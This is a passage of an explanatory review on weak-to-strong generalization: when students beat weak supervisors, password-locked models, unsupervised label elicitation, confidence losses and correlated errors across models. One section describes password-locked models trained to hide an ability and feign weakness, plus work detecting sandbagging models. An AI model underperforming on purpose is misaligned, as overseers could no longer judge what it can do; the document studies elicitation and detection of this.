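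The architecture, supervisor and labels stayed the same, so pre-training must have made the difference. But a language model at step 4,000 has learned little about language and would probably have done badly even with correct labels. If so, we would expect it to fail under every explanation of the gains, and the early checkpoints don't support the latent-ability view over the others.

The cause of the levelling-off is also unclear. Yao and colleagues attribute it to errors in the supervisor's labels, but the accuracy of linear probes they trained on the checkpoints with correct labels levelled off too. The student may have stopped improving because further pre-training no longer improved its representation of helpfulness.

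Probe accuracy was a fairly good predictor of how well a checkpoint would learn from weak labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, its R² with student accuracy (the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.90 on harmlessness and 0.66 on helpfulness for Pythia, and 0.56 and 0.44 for OLMo. Yao and colleagues conclude that probes predict success much better than the usual measure of pre-training progress, which is how well the model predicts unseen text. That holds for Pythia, where the usual measure had an R² of 0.26 on harmlessness and 0.37 on helpfulness, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two were practically tied, at 0.44 for the probes and 0.45 for the usual measure.

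Some of this correlation may come from the design. Yao and colleagues report the student's accuracy with a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. If only the classifier was trained, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations, with the student trained on weak labels and the probe on correct ones. We would then expect their accuracies to rise together.

### What a warm start has to provide

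To explain why pre-training helps, Yao and colleagues analyse a model in which the right answer depends on a single direction v\* in the space of inputs, so that y = f(v\*·x). They choose functions f with no straight-line or simple curved trend, which makes the skill too hard to learn in a single training step. Pre-training finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. The student starts from that direction and then learns from the weak labels.

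A student that starts in a random direction is almost unaligned with the target when the space has many dimensions. If the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d, the number of dimensions, it makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. By assumption, the supervisor has some real alignment with the target, so it stays better aligned than the student.

A "warm start" puts the student close enough to v\* that training on the weak labels keeps pulling it toward the truth. After T training steps, the expected squared distance between the student's direction and v\* is at most

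c × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − c) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where c = (1 − δμ/d)ᵀ

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here τ is the alignment at the edge of the safe region, μ describes how strongly the task pulls the student toward the truth inside it, φ is the bias that the supervisor's errors add to that pull, δ sets the step size, and G describes the noise in each step. As training goes on, c falls and the bound moves from the distance at the edge of the region to a floor. Smaller steps lower the first part of the floor, but only a better supervisor can lower the second.

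The theorem needs four conditions.

1. The dominant direction in the pre-training data must stand out from the noise.
2. It must lie close to v\*.
3. The supervisor's bias φ must be at most μ × √((1 − τ) ÷ 2).
4. The steps must be small.

These conditions are demanding. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues could guarantee a safe region reaching only 0.6° to 6.1° from the truth. Even at 6.1°, τ is about 0.994, and the supervisor's bias can be no more than about 5% of μ. If there are four examples per dimension and the data vary 11 times as much along the dominant direction as along any other, the second condition requires that direction to be within about 4.6° of the target, so pre-training would have to supply nearly the whole answer.

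The proof also does little to explain how a student overtakes its supervisor. It guarantees that the student stays in the safe region and so ends up closer to the truth than a supervisor outside it, but the student was already closer before it received any labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the initial student was 4.1 points behind its supervisor.

The simulations are closer to the real experiments, and their safe region was around 50°, far wider than the proof guarantees. Most of the successful students again started ahead, with an alignment with the truth of 0.7 or 0.9 against the supervisor's 0.5. But in another simulation, a student with a larger initial error than the supervisor's overtook it, provided the learning rate was neither too small nor too large. When the learning rate was too high, even students with excellent starts ended up no better than a random direction.

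### A hidden ability planted on purpose

In ordinary experiments, nobody knows exactly what the student could already do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability in a model. They trained the model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's accuracy with the password shows what it can do, so researchers can test whether another method brings out that ability without the password.

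The team did this with 7-billion-parameter models on coding, maths problems, bug explanation and multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on the first three tasks. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use yes-or-no labels, which carry even less.

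Greenblatt and colleagues then replaced the good solutions with ones from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The student became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own accuracy with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. So weak supervision can leave much of an ability hidden even when the student certainly has it. An ordinary student's failure to match its ceiling model is therefore not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

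Greenblatt and colleagues think the student beat Llama 7B because it found Llama's errors too hard to imitate fully. If so, two of the explanations for weak-to-strong gains work together, since the student has a latent ability to give good answers and uses it because it can't copy its teacher exactly.

In one check, they fine-tuned the locked model on a few answers from the model it had learned to imitate. These answers were no better than the ones it was already giving, yet its accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, presumably because the training had disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to account for the main results, but it means that a gain after weak training need not come from information in the labels.

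The team also tested a case where answers could be checked but no good solutions were available. The locked model produced its own attempts, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability on code and bug explanations. It did much worse on maths when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves so few maths problems that there was almost nothing to reward. Starting with a few demonstrations from the larger Pythia 7B helped a great deal, so weak demonstrations can be a useful first step even if they can't bring out the whole ability.

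A planted ability is probably easier to recover than a natural one. On most of the tasks, the team had first trained the model to do the task as well as possible, which would make the ability unusually salient. They had then hidden it with a fairly short round of fine-tuning. In small models that learned the password rule from the beginning, recovery took two to four times as much data. Planting an ability also doesn't show where all of a gain comes from. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where one team tried to detect models that another team had made to underperform, training on a single example raised a password-locked model's accuracy above what it reached with its password.

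### Labels from the student itself

If the supervisor only shows the student which ability to use, the student might manage without a supervisor. Jiaxin Wen, Zachary Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches in four steps for a set of labels that fit together according to the pre-trained model.

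1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the labels so far.
3. Repair contradictions. Two different answers to the same maths problem, for instance, can't both be right.
4. Keep the new label if the whole set now scores better, and otherwise keep it only with a small probability that shrinks over time.

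The score rewards labels that the model can predict from one another and subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Predictability matters because many wrong sets of labels contain no contradictions. For example, a set could consistently label lying as more harmless than honesty, but a model trained on a lot of human writing assigns these labels a lower probability than the opposite ones.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources.

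| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Guessing a blog author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one human label per example) |

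On the first three tasks this leaves very little for a supervisor to add. The model's own labels also did better than those from GPT-4o, a more heavily trained model. One reason may be that the mistakes in a model's own labels fit its concept of the task. In a separate test with prompts, random mistakes did more harm than the model's own mistakes, though both sets of labels were equally accurate.

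The method fails when the model has no cue to the right concept. The team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better, and the model did no better than guessing. Here a supervisor would contribute a single fact, which one sentence of instructions could supply instead.

They also trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet, which was a harder case. With 5,000 comparisons, the unsupervised version did worse on average than one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels seem to have taught the model something, or at least drawn out something that its own labels could not. With only 512 human labels, however, supervised training did worse than unsupervised training on 5,000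 unlabelled comparisons.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. It proves that a model can improve on its own labels when what it learned in pre-training closely approximates how the task's data are generated. The method uses no labels for the task, but the model has already learned part of what it needs in pre-training.

In a follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used less convenient data to test several unsupervised methods, as well as methods that train on easy questions with the aim of doing well on hard ones. Instead of coherence maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back into its prompt. This method had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

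They built three kinds of difficult data. The first contained a feature more salient than the truth. For example, political statements had both a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The second had unbalanced training examples, such as computer commands that were nearly all harmless. The third mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether the model would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any kind, and combining methods only partly helped.

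This suggests that a weak supervisor can show a consistent student which concept to learn, which the student can't work out for itself. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 political statements as true or false with 70% accuracy, and its mistakes have nothing to do with politics. About 700 of its labels then match the truth and about 500 match labels based on political leaning, so the supervisor's labels favour the right concept. But if the supervisor judges partly by political leaning, its labels may favour the wrong concept, and more labels won't help.

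### Students that gain without pre-training

Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature networks show weak-to-strong gains without pre-training, as does the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Yao and colleagues call pre-training an essential prerequisite for such gains, but they discuss results like these and limit their claim to large language models.

The two kinds of result are compatible because they compare the student with different supervisors. In the random-feature theory, both models have random features, and the student has more of them. In the checkpoint study, the supervisor was pre-trained and the earliest students were not. Pythia at step 0 is a random network, and with a linear classifier on top it is much like the student in the random-feature theory. It had about seven times as many parameters as its supervisor, but that did not make up for the supervisor's pre-training.

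Whether a student needs pre-training also depends on the number of labels. The proof that a random start fails assumes that the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. In Awano and Suzuki's example, a learner with no pre-training can find the target direction by ordinary gradient descent, but it needs about 10¹⁸ examples. Pre-training therefore reduces the number of examples needed to a practical level. A student can do without it if the task is simple enough or there are enough labels, but real experiments have a few thousand labels and tasks that depend on understanding language.

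### Answers the student may have read

Burns and colleagues worry that a student's latent ability may come from answers people wrote in its pre-training text, and the same concern applies to most of this evidence.

The narrower version of the problem is that the student has already read the test questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues give several reasons to think this had little effect on their results. Before any training, their Llama models scored 48% on the maths task and 60% on the misconceptions, which is close to guessing. This is weak evidence, because the same models later scored 77% and 91% without any outside labels, so the low starting scores don't show that the models lacked the knowledge. The other reasons are stronger. Earlier work found that rewarding Qwen models at random raised their benchmark scores, a sign of leaked answers, but that Llama models didn't improve in this way.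 And the data for the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment were not in that model's pre-training text. The Qwen finding is more of a concern for Goel and colleagues, because one of their three students was Qwen2.5 7B.

The checkpoint study gives a cleaner test, at least for Pythia. EleutherAI put together Pythia's training text in 2020, and both preference datasets date from 2022, so that text can't have included the comparisons. Pythia still learned to outperform its supervisor on them.

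The broader version is harder to rule out. Pythia's pre-training data did not include those comparisons, but it did include a great deal of advice, argument and criticism in which people show what they find helpful or harmful. A model that learns to judge helpfulness from such text learns from people who are good at judging it. Password-locked models don't avoid this problem either, because the team had trained part of the hidden ability into the model with GPT-4's solutions or known correct answers.

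The blog task comes closest to an ability that human judges lack. Five annotators guessed an author's gender correctly about 60% of the time on a test sample, and their labels for the training examples were only 53.8% correct. Prompting the model with those labels brought out much less than its full ability, while its own labels raised its accuracy to about 80%. The model could learn this skill without any human judge being that good at it, because many bloggers mention facts about themselves that reveal their gender. Pre-training text can therefore contain the answers to questions that people answer badly. It is less clear what would supply the answer to a question such as whether a million lines of code are safe, since the people who wrote the text may not have known it either.

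## Whether a student can keep the supervisor's knowledge and reject its errors

When a training label contradicts the student's own answer, either the supervisor is right and the student can learn from it, or the supervisor is wrong. The label alone doesn't show which, because a supervisor that is 80% sure of "yes" gives 0.8 whether or not "yes" is correct. A student that adopts every such label copies the supervisor's errors, and one that ignores them all gains nothing from the supervisor's knowledge.

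Whether a student does better on average by keeping its own answers or accepting the supervisor's depends on how much it has learned so far. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the supervisor is right in only about 22% of its disagreements with the ceiling model. A student as good as the ceiling model should therefore always keep its own answer. It would score 86.3%, compared with 79.2% if it always took the supervisor's answer, though it would miss the 2.9 points that only the supervisor gets right. If the initial student's error consistency with the supervisor is 0.5, the supervisor is right in about 62% of their disagreements, so the student does better to accept the labels. The best simple policy is for the student to follow the supervisor early in training and keep its own answers later.

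### What overall accuracy rewards

A student's correction rate is its accuracy on questions that only the ceiling model gets right, and its transfer rate is its accuracy on questions that only the supervisor gets right. Goel and colleagues' students averaged 71.9% for correction and 42.2% for transfer, though the transfer rate probably includes some lucky guesses.

If a student agreed with its supervisor equally often whether the supervisor was right or wrong, the two rates would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 114%. Across the 12 model pairs, the sum ranges only from 110% to 118%, although the transfer rate alone varies by about 15 points, so the pairs differ more in how closely the student follows its supervisor than in how well it separates good labels from bad ones. A sum above 100% doesn't show that the student learned to judge labels, because a large model that never saw them could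 also exceed 100% by knowing many of the answers.

A one-point rise in the correction rate also adds more to the student's accuracy (about 0.10 points) than a one-point rise in the transfer rate (about 0.03 points). A training method can therefore lose three points of transfer for each point of correction it gains and still slightly improve accuracy. As a result, researchers who tune their methods for accuracy will tend to favour students that ignore what only the supervisor knows.

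On new questions, Goel and colleagues' students fell back on their prior leanings. They corrected more of the supervisor's errors but picked up less of its knowledge, and the two effects were about equal in size. Overall accuracy was almost the same on the training and test sets, at roughly 84%, if the four groups of questions make up similar shares of each. Having seen the supervisor's label changed which questions the students got right but had little effect on how many.

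### How far students imitate their supervisors

Burns and colleagues found that students began copying their supervisors' errors even with limited data. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. The much larger students seem to have learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen many times.

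To measure the damage, the team compared ordinary training with the ideal but "cheating" rule of stopping when accuracy on correct labels is highest.

| Setting | Ideal stopping compared with | Extra share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Training to the end | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | Training to the end | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping by agreement with weak labels | 10 points |
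| Language tasks, large size gap | Stopping by agreement with weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large size gap, with the confidence term | Stopping by agreement with weak labels | About 5 points |

Burns and colleagues note that test noise may slightly inflate the ideal figures, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training recovers only part of the lost performance, presumably because agreement keeps rising while the student learns the supervisor's errors.

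Early stopping may also keep the student from learning some of what the supervisor knows. If the student learns simple patterns first, it would learn any harder parts of the supervisor's knowledge late in training, along with the finer details of the supervisor's mistakes. The experiments did not test this.

The team also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. After plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of all questions.

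Larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong for questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the team, because a larger model has more capacity to copy the supervisor. They suggest that pre-trained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data, and cite similar findings from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

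Larger students agree less with their supervisor's errors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they can keep its knowledge and reject its errors. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right, so larger students would agree less with the errors just by knowing more answers. Chess is a better test, since a student can reject a bad move and still choose another bad one. In chess, agreement also fell as students grew, but so did the share of the performance gap they recovered, so the extra disagreement was not always an improvement.

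Goel and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much students copy their supervisor's mistakes. The students agreed with the supervisor on about 95% of the questions it got right and 59% of those it got wrong. These shared mistakes cover about 12.3% of all questions. The ceiling model, which never saw the supervisor's labels, also gets most of them wrong (9.5% of all questions), so those mistakes may come from a weakness that both models have. Imitation is a more likely explanation for the remaining 2.8% of questions.

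### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues then built supervisors whose errors they controlled. In one set of tests, they used a model's activations on science questions as a fixed list of features. Each supervisor was a linear probe on only the first part of the list, and the student was a probe on all of it, so the student could represent any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled 13,000 more.

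The students improved little on these supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The team then replaced the labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the earlier accuracy, so the errors followed no pattern. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third test, the team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random errors but not the supervisor's own.

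The same filtering would remove some of the supervisor's knowledge. If the supervisor knows one obscure fact about a chemical and gives a correct label that contradicts everything else the student has learned, the label looks like a random error to the student. The supervisor's knowledge carries over to new questions only if it forms a pattern the student can learn, but the student can learn systematic errors in the same way.

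The team also fine-tuned whole models on several sets of labels that were all as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. Depending on the set, the errors fell at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently correct. Results varied widely. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's. With random errors, they often improved throughout training.

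In the most extreme test, the team added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own. This made copying trivial, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed a real gain.

### How the confidence term works

The confidence term, which Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss, was their most successful attempt to stop students from copying errors on the language tasks. The loss is the number that training tries to make small:

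loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's answer, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's answer, student's rounded answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The first part of the formula rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, and the second rewards it for being more confident in its own answer. The rounded answer is 1 if the student's probability of yes is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method sets the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as yes. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

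The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the student leans toward no, so its rounded answer is 0. The target is 0.8 at the start of training, then falls to 0.6 when α reaches 0.25, to 0.4 at α = 0.5, and to 0.2 at α = 0.75.

Once α passes 0.5, the training target favors the student's answer however confident the supervisor is. For the largest students, that happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, a contradicting label can lower the student's confidence in its answer but can't by itself reverse it, provided the threshold is near 0.5. Labels on other questions can still reverse the answer, because all the answers depend on the same model weights.

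The confidence term trains the student to follow the supervisor first and its own predictions later. This works well when the student soon becomes the better judge, but it doesn't distinguish informative labels from mistaken ones. That fits the results, since the large gains came with the largest students, while smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it. The term also failed to help on some datasets where the two models were close in size, or where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

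The term reduced agreement mainly by making students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of its most successful settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor, whose labels it was trained on.

None of this shows how the confidence term affects transfer. Agreement on the supervisor's correct answers is a poor measure of transfer, since the student could have answered most of those questions anyway. Goel and colleagues trained all their students with the term, so there is no run without it to compare their transfer rate with. That rate might be low partly because the term reinforces the student's own answers.

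### Other ways of trusting the student more

EleutherAI treats the student's tendency toward the truth as a prior belief that competes with the evidence from the labels. It tested several methods that give this tendency more weight, using the same pair of models as in its main experiment.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence term | Blends the student's rounded answers into the labels | Better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but not statistically significant |
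| Entropy term | Blends in the student's answers without rounding them | No convincing gain |
| Confidence window | Trains only on examples the student is unsure about | No convincing gain |
| Relabelling by the student | The trained student relabels its training data and a fresh copy learns from the new labels, twice over | No consistent gain |
| Probe predictions | A simple classifier on the student's activations, fitted to the weak labels, answers the test | Poor on many datasets, better on a few |
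| Filtering | Drops about 10% of labels, those a probe contradicts most strongly | Worse than ordinary training overall |
| Relabelling by a probe | The student trains on the probe's answers instead of the supervisor's | Worse than ordinary training overall |

EleutherAI estimates that its models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues also found little effect from the confidence term, so these results may not apply to larger students. It also suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Goel and colleagues, whose students were of similar size and recovered less than half of the gap.

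Burns and colleagues also tried many methods that failed. They tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Dropout, stronger penalties on large weights, a noise-tolerant loss and requiring students to give the same answer to rephrased questions brought no significant improvement. The team didn't fully tune these methods.

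One of their less successful ideas, and the most interesting for this problem, is to multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescale the products to add up to 1, so that the target favors the more confident model's answer. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4, the target is about 0.86 and the student should change its answer. If the supervisor gives 0.6 and the student 0.1, the target is about 0.14 and the student should keep its answer. This method beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence term. It could help the student both learn what the supervisor knows and reject its errors if each model were less confident when it was wrong.

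### Newer methods and what they would need to show

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to be more selective about labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises detecting whether the student already knows the correct answer. With a perfect test, the student could keep every answer it knows and use the supervisor's label elsewhere, which would bring it to 89.2% in Goel and colleagues' experiment. But the questions that matter for transfer are those the student would get wrong even if trained on correct labels. If it is confident in those wrong answers, a test based on confidence will count them as known, and the student will discard the supervisor's correct labels.

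*Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which labels are trustworthy before the student's training begins and leaves the training itself unchanged. If the estimate is based on how well a label fits the student's own predictions, it will reject the supervisor's special knowledge along with its mistakes. If it can identify the subjects on which the supervisor is reliable, the student could keep more of that knowledge and reject more of the mistakes.

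Showing that either method keeps the supervisor's knowledge and rejects its errors would require measuring the correction and transfer rates with and without the method, on the same pair of models. A better overall score would not be enough. A student can match the ceiling model by correcting every supervisor error that the ceiling model avoids, without learning anything that only the supervisor knows. A student that scores above the ceiling model must get some questions right that the ceiling model gets wrong, but this can also happen because the ceiling model was poorly trained.

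Theory suggests that no fixed blend of the student's and supervisor's predictions can keep the supervisor's knowledge and reject its errors, because a blend of two biased models keeps some of each one's bias, as in Somerstep and colleagues' bound. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about brief training on weak labels. The alternative it proposes has better theoretical properties but is impractical to implement.

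A student also can't learn from unlabelled data how much to trust each supervisor. Li and Cai's two cases can't be told apart without correct labels, but the best blend gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one case, and reverses those weights in the other. An even split is slightly worse than the best blend in both cases, but no method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

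A few correct labels can help a lot here because little information is missing. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of unknown quantities needed to choose the blend is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, however large the student is. For a single supervisor and student, someone could check a sample of their disagreements. If the supervisor is right in 22% of all their disagreements, checking 100 would estimate that figure to within about eight percentage points. This is enough to decide whose answer to prefer on average. Separate samples for each subject could show where the supervisor deserves more trust, but not which individual labels are right.

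## What the answer means for weaker AI and human supervisors

A developer who trains a model on a task that nobody can check reliably has to decide who or what will write the labels. The best choice depends on where the student's gains come from.

If the gains come from eliciting what the student already knows, a modest supervisor may be enough. Its labels only have to favour the right concept among those the student has, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time can do this unless its mistakes favour some other concept. But the method fails on tasks the student doesn't represent, and the developer can't tell from the weak labels which tasks those are. The developer can try the same pair of models on a related task with known answers, though success there doesn't guarantee success on the real one.

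If the gains come from complementary knowledge, a supervisor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can teach the student. A small model trained on one hospital's records might teach a large general model more about that hospital's patients than a second large model could, even if the second large model scored higher on medical exams. The supervisor has to be right where the student is wrong, and the student has to keep those corrections, which current students do only some of the time.

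If the student gains by filtering out errors, the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters more than their number. A supervisor that errs at random on 25% of questions could produce a better student than one that errs on 15%, all about long documents, because the student can easily learn to make the same mistakes on long documents.

If two candidate supervisors are equally accurate, the complementary-knowledge view and the filtering view both imply that a developer should choose the one whose mistakes are less like the student's. The elicitation view gives little reason not to. Developers can therefore follow this rule without knowing which view is right, as long as they have dissimilar supervisors to choose from.

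### Whether models are making the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They took 130 models' published answers to two sets of hard multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA score, which measures shared mistakes beyond chance, with the other models in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since a company may train one of its models on another's outputs. The average rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets and within individual subjects.

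The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture (Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer) did not seem enough to make models more diverse. Goel and colleagues consider these findings about the cause preliminary.

Convergence would reduce how often one model is right where the other is wrong. For example, if two models are both right on 80% of questions and their error consistency is 0.2, each is right where the other is wrong on 12.8% of all questions. At an error consistency of 0.6, that falls to 6.4%. But the main comparison was between models of similar accuracy, and a weak supervisor is by definition less accurate than the ceiling model, so the finding applies most directly to using one strong model to supervise another.

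In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. The comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. More accurate pairs agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the team allowed for whether the models came from the same company and, on the Hugging Face data, shared an architecture. Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on HELM, but less than a shared company or architecture on Hugging Face's much larger and mostly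 open collection.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Choosing one to supervise the other for the sake of variety would have gained almost nothing.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A weak supervisor would likely underrate a stronger student for the same reason.

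### How much of the similarity is real

Some of the apparent similarity may come from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and has an independent 50% chance on each question in the hard half. Each model scores 75%, so by the usual formula two models would agree on 62.5% of questions by chance. They actually agree on 75%, which gives an error consistency of 0.33 even though their errors on the hard questions are independent.

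Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not a significant factor because, in a different test, similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

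The correction measures a question's difficulty only by how many models get it wrong, so it counts a blind spot that all the models share as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models seemed to disappear, but it came back as they added other companies' models. They say they can't tell whether HELM's models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

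The cause of the agreement matters less for weak-to-strong training than for the debate about similarity. If the supervisor and the student both get a question wrong, the supervisor can't teach the student the right answer, whether the question is hard or the two models learned the same mistake. The cause does matter when the developer considers replacing the supervisor, because one with a different background might correct a shared mistake but probably wouldn't help with a question that is hard for everyone.

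Work from 2026 outside multiple-choice tests gives mixed support for convergence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Much of that correlation may come from how the study measures error, as the model's probability minus the actual outcome. Forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. The study also finds signs that the models had already seen some of the outcomes.

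Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, which aren't independent, and trading is a special case.

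Their analysis is still useful for a developer who hopes to average out mistakes by using several AI supervisors. If each of N supervisors has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding supervisors shrinks only the first part. In the trading experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and the part that averaging can't remove was 0.010. Averaging four models would reduce the variance to about 0.013, and averaging more could not reduce it below 0.010. If supervisors' labels behave the same way, a large panel would remove about half of the error, and the student may learn the rest.

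### Finding a dissimilar supervisor without correct answers

CAPA requires some questions with known answers, which a developer may lack. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to detect differences between models from ordinary text. They collected the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two replies together:

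distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) ÷ size of the larger

where all sizes are after compression. If two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100) ÷ 120, or about 0.42. Replies that share many patterns compress well together and have a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the part of the distance that they could predict from copies of the replies with their bytes in random order, so that the result reflects how the models arrange text and not merely which characters they use.

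They compared these distances with the same models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that were farther apart shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The correlation was negative, as expected, on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and individually significant on only four.

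A developer could use such a test to shorten a list of candidate supervisors, but it doesn't show which of them are accurate. Nobody has yet trained students under supervisors chosen this way, so it is unknown whether the differences the test detects lead to larger gains.

### What people know that models may not

On some tasks, human supervisors have knowledge that a model can't replace, because their judgement defines the right answer. If the task is to write replies that a company's customers will find useful, the customers decide what is useful. A model may predict their verdict well, but it can't be more right than they are. People may also know facts that aren't in the training text, such as what a client said in a meeting last week.

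*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares the sentences that models and human readers picked out, and offers some evidence that human choices remain distinctive. The agreement score between two models was 0.056 for models from 2024 and 0.178 for models from 2026. The later score is more than four times the score between two readers. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which two readers agree with each other.

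If dissimilarity is the test, people would then make better supervisors for a new model than other new models would. But the readers also disagreed with one another, with agreement of only about 0.04. Differences that vary from person to person resemble random noise, so a student may filter them out and learn only what the readers have in common. Choosing sentences is also a matter of taste, so we can't tell from the study whether people are right where models are wrong on questions of fact.

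### The worry that human errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues think human supervision is riskier than their experiments suggest, because a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if it learned from human text. Training it on human labels might then teach it to give the answers a person would give, including the mistakes, instead of using its greater abilities.

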